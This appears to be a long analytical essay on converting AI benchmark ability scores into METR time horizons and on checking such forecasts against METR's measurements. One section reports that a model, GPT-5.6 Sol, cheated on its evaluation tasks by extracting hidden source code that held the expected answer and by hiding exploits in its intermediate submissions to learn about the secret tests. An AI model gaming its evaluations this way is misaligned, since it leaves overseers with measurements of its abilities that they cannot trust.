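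The remedy is to fit one line from release month to score and another from release month to log horizon, then compare each model's two residuals, which leave out the time trend. For GPT-4o's release date, the lines predict a score of 1.98 and a horizon of 20 minutes, but it scored 1.77 and had a horizon of 9.2 minutes. It was below the trend on both, as expected if the score carries information about the horizon beyond what the release date gives.

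Across all seven models, the two sets of residuals are still correlated, with an R² of 0.66. The slope falls from 3.19 to 2.07, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 4.1. GPT-4o accounts for about three-fifths of the remaining association. Adding the score to the date probably improves predictions of horizons, but seven models are barely enough to show it.

Comparing models released close together is a simpler way to do much the same thing. The table lists the five models from 2025 in order of release and compares the change in horizon that the seven-model line predicts with the change METR measured.

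| From | To | Months apart | Predicted change | Measured change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 2 | ×2.5 | ×1.7 |
| o3 | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | ×0.45 | ×0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Grok 4 | 2 | ×2.2 | ×1.3 |
| Grok 4 | GPT-5 | 1 | ×1.6 | ×1.3 |

The line predicts the direction of the change correctly in all four cases, including the one where the newer model has the lower score, but it overestimates the size of the change each time.

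Part of the original slope may have come from the trend over time. Noise in the scores could also explain the drop, and it distorts the slope more here because removing the trend leaves the scores with a variance of only 0.025. Errors with a variance of 0.01 would make up 40% of that, and correcting for them would raise the slope from 2.07 to about 3.4, the same as the corrected slope for the full data. If the typical error were 0.07 instead of 0.1, the corrected slope would be only about 2.6. The specialisation of Claude models also contributes, since Claude Opus 4 appears in two of the four pairs. A larger calibration set, with several models from each half-year, would help to separate these explanations.

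R² also depends on how widely the scores are spread. The line fitted to the five models from 2025 has a typical miss of 18%, compared with 35% for the line fitted to the seven. The five still have a lower R², 0.81 instead of 0.95, because their scores span less than half the range. The typical miss is therefore more useful for judging how wrong a converted horizon might be.

### The ceiling of the task suite

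No task in TH1.1 takes a person longer than 30 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra counts 19 software tasks above 8 hours, while METR counts 31, possibly because it includes tasks of exactly 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of Cotra's 19 at least some of the time and four reliably.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks. If its success curve has a slope β of 1, its 50% horizon is 32 hours. If β is 0.6, the horizon is 81 hours. The two curves differ little on the longest tasks in the suite. At 30 hours, the success rates are 52% and 64%, a difference of about one task in ten, and the suite has too few tasks of that length to show which horizon is right. The shortage of long tasks also explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, with an upper end 5.5 times the estimate and a lower end equal to the estimate divided by 2.3. When a bootstrap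 draw leaves out some of the few long tasks that the model failed, the fitted horizon rises sharply.

A converted horizon of 60 hours therefore can't be confirmed or refuted on TH1.1. Measured horizons above 16 hours don't belong in the calibration set either. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which fits trends to METR's data, leaves out models above that limit, following METR's own rule. In a conversion line, however, this rule flattens the top. If two models both have a true horizon of 16 hours, and METR measures one at 13 and the other at 20, only the low measurement stays in. Dropping every model above a chosen ability score avoids the problem, because the score doesn't depend on METR's measurement error.

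METR's newer task suite, TH2, from Kinniment and colleagues, can measure longer horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human times for the new long tasks as estimates. If these are as rough as METR's earlier estimates, TH2's longer range comes with noisier task times.

### Checking a forecast for October 2028

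Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best ability scores by three years. They expected a score of around 4.4 by October 2028 and converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Their formula gives 3.69 × 4.4 − 4.58 = 11.656, and exp(11.656) is about 115,000 minutes, or 1,920 hours. That is 48 weeks of 40 working hours or 11.4 calendar weeks of 168 hours, so neither conversion gives 17 weeks.

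The paper's interval is in calendar weeks of 168 hours, as if the person worked day and night. Starting from GPT-5's score of 2.65, growth of 0.45 units a year (the low end of the trend's interval) leads to 4.00 after three years, and growth of 0.67 (the high end) leads to 4.66. The formula converts these scores to 440 and 5,020 hours. Dividing by 168 gives 2.6 and 30 weeks, which match the ends of the paper's interval.

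The central figure of 17 weeks is harder to reproduce. Growth of 0.55 units a year leads to a score of 4.30, which converts to 7.9 calendar weeks. The forecast chart's caption mentions an increase of 1.8 units, which would lead to 4.45 and 13.8 weeks. A 17-week horizon requires a score of about 4.5. Taken literally, 17 calendar weeks are 2,856 hours, or about 71 working weeks. With the 2,000-hour working year that *The Customer Is the Builder* uses, that is 1.4 years of one person's work, much more than most readers would take "17 weeks" to mean.

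The growth rate alone reproduces both ends of the interval, so the interval leaves out any error in the conversion line. That error is large this far from the measured models. If the line pivots around a score of 2.2, near the middle of the seven models, lowering or raising its slope by 10% moves the answer from 1,920 hours to about 850 or 4,300, a factor of 2.25 each way. Keeping the constant at −4.58 instead gives 380 or 9,750 hours, a factor of five each way, but this overstates the error because the line would no longer fit the measured models.

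The prediction interval accounts for both uncertainty in the slope and scatter around the line. A score of 4.4 is 1.75 units above GPT-5, while the seven models span only 1.05 units from weakest to strongest. The line fitted to them predicts 790 hours at a score of 4.4, with a 95% interval from about 110 to 5,500 hours. Adding the uncertainty in the growth rate, treated as independent, widens the interval from a factor of seven to about nine in each direction. The range then runs from roughly two working weeks to three and a half working years.

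METR's measurements offer a rough comparison. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's report that the best models could finish tasks of about a work week in November 2026, with a doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace held for the 23 months to October 2028, 40 hours would become about 3,400, or 20 calendar weeks. That is close to 17 weeks, but a doubling time of 4.5 months would give only about 1,400 hours.

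Horizons this long may also no longer correspond to single tasks. Cotra argues that people can rarely split an hour of debugging among several workers but nearly always can, and should, split a project that takes years. A year-long project may then be a bundle of tasks that each take a few weeks, and an AI model that can do those tasks might be able to carry out projects of almost any length. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring such projects by the calendar time a large team would need. A line fitted to one person's hours could not predict horizons on that new scale.

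## Predicting AI models before they are measured

Nobody can check the October 2028 forecast for almost two years. But forecasters have converted the scores of new AI models shortly before METR measured them, and METR has since published results for several. These cases are a harder test of a conversion line than its R², because the forecasters couldn't adjust their lines to fit results that didn't exist yet.

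### Three leading models in December 2025

By 14 December 2025, Epoch AI had converted the ECI scores of three new models into predicted time horizons. Two secondary accounts, by Mordi in Aigazine and Dan (2025) in *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News*, give about 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, about 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and about 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Mordi adds that the ECI matched METR's existing results with an R² of 0.92.

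METR hadn't yet published a horizon for any of the three models. It added Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December, Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February and GPT-5.2 on 4 February. Epoch's predictions came five days earlier for Opus 4.5 and about seven weeks earlier for the other two.

Epoch's prediction was about 30% too high for Gemini 3 Pro and 46% too low for Opus 4.5, as the comparison with BRIDGE showed. For GPT-5.2, Epoch predicted 3.5 hours, which was also too low. METR's original figure was 6.6 hours (*AGI Progress Journal*, 2026), and its corrected figure in March was 5.9 hours (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). Epoch's prediction was 41% below the corrected figure.

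Epoch also ranked the models in the wrong order. It put Gemini 3 Pro first, GPT-5.2 second and Opus 4.5 last, but METR measured the longest horizon for GPT-5.2 and the shortest for Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.6. If it had ignored the differences between the three scores and predicted 3.5 hours for every model, roughly the average of its own predictions, the typical error would have been a factor of 1.4.

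Much of the error came from the scores, which Epoch computed when the models were new. GPT-5.2 was three days old on 14 December. At 5 points per doubling, the predicted horizons imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 2.4 points below Gemini 3 Pro, and Opus 4.5 about 4.6 points below. The scores have since moved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page on Epoch's site, now lists 155 for GPT-5.2, 153 for Gemini 3 Pro and 152 for Opus 4.5. Applying the December line to these later scores brings the predictions much closer to METR's results:

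| Model | Prediction in December 2025 | Same line, later ECI score | METR's measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 h | 5.6 h | 5.9 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 h | 3.7 h | 4.8 h |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 h | 4.3 h | 3.7 h |

The typical prediction error falls to a factor of 1.2. This result was calculated in hindsight, and Epoch changed its fitting method in the meantime, so the comparison mixes two versions of the index. It still suggests that forecasters who can wait a few weeks for more benchmark results should do so.

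The remaining errors resemble earlier ones. Opus 4.5 did better on METR's software tasks than its general score implied, as earlier Claude models had, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. tdko, who had expected more from Gemini 2.5 Pro because it was so good otherwise, reported that METR measured a time horizon of only 39 minutes for it, compared with about 90 for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4.

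METR's change of task suite in January explains little of the error in Epoch's predictions. Epoch made them before the enlarged TH1.1 suite existed, and METR measured Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 after introducing it. Strong models tend to get longer horizons on TH1.1, which could explain part of why the prediction for GPT-5.2 was too low. But the prediction for Gemini 3 Pro was too high, and the change makes that harder to explain. METR's figure for Opus 4.5 comes from the old suite, so the change did not affect it.

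### Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and one puzzle benchmark

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, almost immediately after. A forecaster on a web forum tried to predict both models' time horizons before METR published them. The forecaster first asked followers on Twitter, whose guesses averaged 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

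The developers had published scores for the new models mainly on benchmarks outside the ECI, so the ECI wasn't enough for the conversion. The forecaster added four benchmarks: SWE-Bench Pro (software issues), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work), GDPval-AA (professional work) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles). An IRT fit on ten benchmarks, all either agentic or difficult tests of reasoning, then gave each model a new ability score.

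The forecaster fitted the conversion line to only the eight models METR had measured from the period after o3's release in 2025. He or she gave stronger models more weight, up to twice that of the weakest, and fitted separate lines for 50% and 80% horizons. The line matched GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 very well, but both were among the eight models used to fit it, so the match is little evidence of how well the line would predict new models.

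In this fit, Anthropic's Claude models had slightly shorter horizons than the line predicted, and several OpenAI models had longer ones. Ho and colleagues had found the opposite for Claude models. The difference is probably due to the choice of benchmarks, since a score built largely from coding and agentic tests already reflects Claude models' strength in software.

Of the two new models, GPT-5.3-Codex had scores on only three of the benchmarks and Opus 4.6 on only four. The only benchmark they shared was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% and Opus 4.6 scored 63% with the same scaffold. Those scores suggested the two were about equal, but Opus 4.6 also had an extremely high score on ARC-AGI-2, which had the highest fitted difficulty of the benchmarks. The line's prediction for GPT-5.3-Codex was about what the Twitter followers had guessed, and its prediction for Opus 4.6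 was much higher.

The forecaster didn't believe the line's prediction. Anthropic had published a result on ARC-AGI-2 but none on SWE-Bench Pro, which looked like a choice of favourable benchmarks, and OpenAI may have been selective too. Starting from the line, the forecaster used personal judgment to guess 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6.

Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including another very high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster refitted everything on 20 February, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the longest predicted time horizon, at 11 hours. GPT-5.3-Codex came out slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither had any new results.

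For example, suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, so a model that scores 73% on it has an implied ability of 3.5. Then a second model also scores 73%, but its results on a dozen other benchmarks place its ability firmly at 3.0. To fit the second model's results, the benchmark's estimated difficulty has to drop to about 2.5, which lowers the first model's implied ability to 3.0. If the first model's overall score is the average of its implied abilities on four benchmarks, that score falls by 0.125 units. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, this shortens the model's predicted horizon by 37%.

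METR published its measurements the same day, 20 February. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours (about 12 after the March correction) and GPT-5.3-Codex had one of 6.5 hours, according to *AGI Progress Journal*. If the correction lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon by the same proportion as GPT-5.2's, it would now be about 5.8 hours.

The first fit correctly predicted that Opus 4.6 was far ahead, but the forecaster overruled it. The refit, which used more data, got the order wrong. The forecaster's personal guesses were 28% too low for Opus 4.6 and 27% too high for GPT-5.3-Codex, although both were slightly better than the followers' guesses.

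One pair of models is not enough to show that ARC-AGI-2 predicts software horizons well. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 also depends heavily on which tasks are included, dropping to just over 7 hours without the tasks that METR has made public. The forecaster's 8.7 hours lies between METR's two figures.

Reasoning settings may explain part of the error for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's published scores were for the "xhigh" setting. In the calibration set, METR had run GPT-5.2 on "high" and GPT-5 probably on "medium". If a developer's scores come from a higher setting than METR's, the converted horizon will be too long, as it was here.

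### Anthropic's own index and Mythos Preview

Alexander Barry, the statistician who also modelled METR's 80% horizons, made the next set of predictions in spring 2026. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* converts scores from Anthropic's own index, the AECI, into time horizons. Barry had to read the scores off a chart because Anthropic published them only in that form. At 5 points per doubling, misreading a score by half a point would change the horizon by about 7%, which is small compared with the other sources of error.

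Barry's lines predicted 18.8 hours at 50% success and 2.6 hours at 80% for Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic launched on 7 April, they predicted 40.3 and 5.5 hours. Only the 80% predictions could be properly tested, because both 50% predictions were above the 16 hours that TH1.1 can measure reliably.

Barry's predictions changed when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had calculated the new model's AECI from 11 benchmarks, down from 25 at earlier launches. Every score on the new chart had shifted slightly, which Barry took to mean that Anthropic had recalculated them all on the smaller set. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* repeats the regression:

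| Model | 50% horizon, 25 benchmarks | 50% horizon, 11 benchmarks | 80% horizon, 25 benchmarks | 80% horizon, 11 benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 h | 15.4 h | 2.6 h | 2.2 h |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | no prediction | 20.0 h | no prediction | 2.8 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 h | 33.8 h | 5.5 h | 4.6 h |

Reducing the number of benchmarks from 25 to 11 shortened the predicted horizons by 15% to 18%. Mythos Preview's predicted horizon was 2.1 times that of Opus 4.7 before the reduction and 2.2 times after. This supports the comparison between the two models, but it is weaker evidence that the predicted horizons themselves are accurate, because the smaller set presumably overlaps with the larger one and both regressions use METR's horizons for the same older models.

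On 8 May, between the two posts, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Barry's first prediction for the 80% horizon, 5.5 hours, was 77% too high, and the revised 4.6 hours would have been 48% too high.

Barry replied that METR had tested a version from February or March, while Anthropic's AECI score was for the version it launched in April. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had found a substantial gap between the early and launch versions on some of its cybersecurity tests, and Barry thought a similar gap in software engineering was plausible.

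Barry's explanation has independent support, but it may not account for the whole miss. At the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days, a 77% longer horizon represents 108 days of progress and a 48% longer one 75 days, but the two versions were at most about nine weeks apart. That doesn't rule out his explanation, because a model can improve faster than the industry's trend during its last weeks of training. Measurement noise could also explain the miss, since METR's interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which is easily wide enough to allow an error of 48% or even 77%.

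Barry says only a METR result for the launch version could test whether the relation between the AECI and the time horizon still holds. The other two predictions are also open, because METR had no horizon for Opus 4.7 after its May update, and Opus 4.8 came out later. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, uses the TH2 suite. Barry fitted the line to earlier measurements, so a horizon measured on TH2 wouldn't settle a prediction from it unless METR also reported how the two suites compare.

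### When METR has three answers

A prediction is also hard to judge when the measurement is unclear. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests.

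The horizon depends on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | more than 270 h | none given |

Leaving out the runs makes the estimate very uncertain because it removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. A forecast of 20 hours would have been 77% too high under the standard rule and 72% too low under the second. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

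METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol's capability using benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence led it to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. Here the benchmarks served as a check on the horizon, whereas a conversion normally uses them to predict it. The check is limited because a model that cheats on METR's tasks may also cheat on benchmarks, which would inflate its ability score.

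Adding GPT-5.6 Sol to a calibration set at 11.3 hours would also make later predictions depend partly on a measurement that METR itself doesn't trust. It would be better to leave the model out, or to fit the line with and without it and report the difference.

### Recurring faults

Selective publication affects new models more than old ones. By the time a model is old enough to be in the calibration set, independent evaluators such as Epoch have usually tested it, including on benchmarks where it does badly. On launch day, a model has mainly the results its developer chose to publish. The February forecaster trusted Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores more than the others because Google had published a long list with at least one weak result. The forecaster still expected the model to fall short of 11 hours, because Gemini 3 Pro had come in 18.5% below its fitted value. The same shortfall would put Gemini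 3.1 Pro at about 9 hours.

Anthropic's internal index is harder to check because outsiders can't rerun the private benchmarks or see why 14 of them were dropped. The best safeguard is to test how much the prediction changes with different benchmarks. For Opus 4.6, the forecaster could have refitted the scores without ARC-AGI-2 and published both horizons, which would have shown readers that this one result accounted for most of the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

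Benchmark names, like model names, can cause confusion. The forecaster left out newer models' results on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, because it wasn't clear which results came from the revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Mixing results from the two versions could have changed the benchmark's fitted difficulty, and with it the ability score of every model tested on it.

The most damaging omission is a range for each prediction. The February forecast and Barry's posts give only single figures. Epoch's chart had uncertainty bars, as Mordi mentions, but neither account of the predictions gives their width. Mordi wrote that Gemini 3 Pro kept its lead even with the bars. That is doubtful, because the uncertainty in its ECI score alone could lower its predicted 4.9 hours to 3.5, the same as Epoch's prediction for GPT-5.2.

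A rough range is easy to add. With eight calibration models and the scatter of the seven-model line in the earlier tables, a 95% prediction interval extends at least a factor of 2.2 above and below the estimate. The forecaster's 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 would then have been 4 to 19 hours, which includes the followers' guess and METR's 12 hours. The range would also have shown that the forecast was too imprecise to distinguish Opus 4.6 from GPT-5.3-Codex.

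Cotra forecast horizons from their past trend, without using ability scores, but did give a range. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative. The range made it possible to see how far off the forecast was. The early Mythos Preview passed 15 hours, the lower end of the range, in May, with more than seven months of the year left.

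### Predicted and measured horizons

Six predictions can be checked against a usable METR measurement. All six are within a factor of two, three too high and three too low, and they typically miss by a factor of about 1.6. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that is about twelve weeks of progress. METR took eleven weeks to publish a horizon for Gemini 3 Pro, so the typical error in a horizon converted on launch day is about as large as the progress expected during that wait.

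The table gives 50% horizons unless it says otherwise. Where Barry revised a prediction, both values appear.

| Model | Forecast | Predicted | METR's measurement | Predicted ÷ measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Epoch, December 2025 | 4.9 h | 3.7 h | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Epoch, December 2025 | 3.5 h | 5.9 h (first published as 6.6 h) | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Epoch, December 2025 | 2.6 h | 4.8 h (TH1.0) | 0.5 |
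| Claude Opus 4.6 | Forum, February 2026 | 8.7 h | about 12 h (first published as 14.5 h) | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Forum, February 2026 | 8.25 h | 6.5 h (before the March correction) | 1.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% horizon | Barry, spring 2026 | 5.5 h, then 4.6 h | 3.1 h (early version) | 1.8, then 1.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Barry, spring 2026 | 40.3 h, then 33.8 h | at least 16 h (early version) | unknown |
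| Claude Opus 4.7 | Barry, spring 2026 | 18.8 h, then 15.4 h | none as of May 2026 | unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Barry, spring 2026 | 20.0 h | none as of May 2026 | unknown |

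## Does the conversion hold from one generation to the next

All the forecasts in the last table relied on a line fitted to older AI models. Such a line works for the next generation only if a doubling of the horizon still takes the same number of points. Growth rates offer a way to test this without waiting for any single forecast, because

points per doubling = points per year × doubling time in years

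If scores rise by 10 points a year and horizons double every six months, each doubling takes 5 points. If scores then speed up to 20 points a year, the same conversion predicts that horizons will double every three months. If horizons still double every six months, each doubling now takes 10 points, and the old conversion line will overestimate new models' horizons.

Testing whether the conversion holds from one generation to the next requires a change in the pace of progress. While scores and horizons both grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates stays constant even if the two are unrelated. The best opportunity so far came in 2024, when both sped up.

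### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI fitted two connected line segments to the scores of the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the segments meet on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

At 5 points per doubling, these rates correspond to doubling times of 7.2 and 3.9 months, close to the seven and four months that Kwa and colleagues found from METR's tasks.

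The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The seven-month figure covers 2019 to early 2025, which includes part of the fast period, and the 5-point rule was calibrated on models from both periods. Such a rule will get the total growth about right, so the only test is whether it also gets the split between the slow and fast periods right.

Epoch AI's own comparison also fits a fixed conversion less neatly. Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's horizons sped up by only 40%, in October 2024. If the index's growth sped up by a factor of 1.85 and the horizons' by 1.4, each doubling of the horizon took 1.32 times as many index points after the break as before it, for example 5 points instead of 3.8. A fixed conversion would also put both breaks in the same month, but they are six months apart.

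Neither discrepancy is decisive. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval for the index's speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, which includes 1.4. The interval for the date of the break, March 2023 to August 2024, ends before October, but the date of METR's break is also uncertain. In about a fifth of the resampled datasets, a single straight line with no break scored better on one of the two statistical criteria that Epoch AI used.

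### Two generations on one chart

The same Epoch AI page lists ECI scores from December 2025 and METR's TH1.0 horizons, and 26 models appear in both lists. Seventeen are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The other nine, from GPT-4 to a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, answer directly. Separate least-squares lines through the two groups give these results:

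| Group | Models | Shortest and longest horizon | Points per doubling | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-reasoning | 9 | 2 to 30 minutes | 3.6 | 2.4 to 7.4 |
| Reasoning | 17 | 22 minutes to 4.8 hours | 4.8 | 3.5 to 7.8 |

The reasoning models needed 1.33 times as many points per doubling of the time horizon, almost exactly the ratio that Epoch AI's two speed-ups imply. The two results aren't independent, since they use many of the same models.

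A line fitted to the nine older models would have predicted a time horizon of 7.4 hours for GPT-5, but METR measured 2.3 hours. For a reasoning model with an average score, the prediction would have been about twice as long as it should have been. However, the slope fitted to the nine models is so uncertain that an error of this size could be due to chance. The intervals in the table overlap almost completely, and a single line through all 26 models gives 4.8 points per doubling, close to Epoch AI's rule.

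We would also expect fewer points per doubling among the older models, because all nine have horizons between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. METR's way of fitting horizons smooths out most of this effect, so it probably explains only part of the difference.

### A cause that both measures might share

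Even with a perfect match in 2024, the ECI and METR's time horizons could both have sped up because developers got better at training models for tasks that a program can check, while other abilities kept improving at the old rate. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where a program can check them, as in mathematics and coding. The ECI relies on benchmarks of that kind, and METR's tasks are mostly software.

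Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a partial test by comparing the ECI, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress sped up on the first three. For these, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models best predicted held-out data. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast.

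WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on work under such tight limits. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

The shared cause helps a forecaster predict METR's next figure on the same kind of tasks, because it keeps the two measures correlated. But it is a problem for anyone who reads the converted horizon as a measure of general AI ability.

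### The pace since October 2025

Growth in scores may have sped up again. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The public case therefore depends heavily on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index.

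Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the speed-up was about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic system card and reached 1.9 after unreleased models were added.

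If the number of points per doubling stayed constant, the time horizons of Anthropic's models should also have grown 1.9 times as fast. Their doubling time would then have fallen from four months to 2.1 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 2.7 months.

METR's published horizons can barely test whether the conversion holds from one generation to the next. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. METR first estimated their TH1.1 horizons at 5 hours 20 minutes and 14.5 hours respectively, which is a doubling every 51 days, or 1.7 months. That is consistent with the conversion holding, but it is only one pair of models, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 12. Later Anthropic models exceeded what TH1.1 can measure, and the unreleased ones in METR's AECI analysis have no public horizon.

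The speed-up shrinks to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Time horizons could help distinguish between them. If just the earlier scores were too low, early Claude models should lie above a conversion line and later ones on it. If Anthropic consistently tunes less, Claude models should stay above the line.

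Epoch's public index shows a similar change of pace. Epoch AI, however, describes the record among reasoning models as rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Thirteen reasoning models set records between o1-mini in September 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A line through the first seven, up to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, rises by about 13 points a year. A line from GPT-5 Pro through the last six rises by about 18, which is 1.45 times as fast and close to METR's figure for all developers. Each line has only seven points, so this is weak evidence.

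### Points per doubling in 2026

The Information reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is the latest figure. METR's update that month, by Kinniment and colleagues, moved to the TH2 suite. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially on that suite, although models did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

A doubling every 3.6 months is 3.3 doublings a year. If that rate covers the whole period since reasoning models appeared, when the index rose 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to 4.2 points. If it covers only the past year, when the index rose 18 points, each doubling corresponds to 5.5. These values are slightly below and slightly above Epoch's 2025 figure of 5 points per doubling, so the 2026 growth rates give no clear sign that the conversion has changed.

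Individual models give a more direct check. The table starts from GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150 and a TH1.1 horizon of 214 minutes, and applies the 5-point rule to the five later models in the earlier forecasts for which METR has a usable 50% horizon. The ECI scores are those Epoch AI used in September 2026. The horizons are METR's first published values, except that Gemini 3 Pro's may already include the March correction. Opus 4.5's TH1.1 value comes from *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*.

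| Model | Released | ECI | Predicted by the 5-point rule | METR's measurement | Measured ÷ predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 5.4 h | 3.7 h | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 3.6 h | 5.3 h | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 5.6 h | 6.6 h | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 7.1 h | 14.5 h | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 8.4 h | 6.5 h | 0.8 |

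Three models lie above the line and two below, and on average the measured horizons are 14% longer than predicted. Predictions are typically off by a factor of 1.6, the same as for the published forecasts. With errors of that size, the average of five models is uncertain by a factor of about 1.2, so a 14% shift could easily be chance. The 2025 rule still worked for these five models, the last of which came out in February 2026.

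Both Claude models lie above the line, and both came out after October 2025. This slightly supports METR's second explanation, that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, although these scores come from Epoch's index, not Anthropic's.

There is much less evidence for stronger models. Barry's AECI line predicted a longer 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview than METR measured. This would happen if doubling the horizon had started to take more AECI points, but METR tested an earlier version of the model, which could also explain the gap.

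### How a line goes out of date while the models stay the same

The conversion can also shift when no AI model has changed, because Epoch AI and METR both revise their scales.

New benchmark results change existing ECI scores. Between Epoch AI's lists of December 2025 and September 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 140.45 to 142.99, which lengthens its converted horizon by 42% at 5 points per doubling. GPT-5 mini gained 1.7 points, while Claude Opus 4 and o3 barely changed. The lists differ partly because the December fit included models from before 2023 and the September fit did not. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 150 in both lists, but Epoch's page for GPT-5.2, the source of the later scores in the discussion of the December forecasts, gives it 152. The higher score lengthens its converted horizon by about a third.

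Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. These scores anchor the scale between those values but not above them. The record of 174 in November 2026 is 24 points above GPT-5, more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a refit stretched the part of the scale above 150 by 10%, a score of 174 would become 176.4, and the converted time horizon would grow by 39%.

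The benchmarks behind the index change as well. Bogaart and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that Epoch had begun tracking 13 more benchmarks and that seven of them fed into the ECI. Epoch then replaced the fitting procedure with the Bayesian version that Barry described in a report that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates to 4 November 2026.

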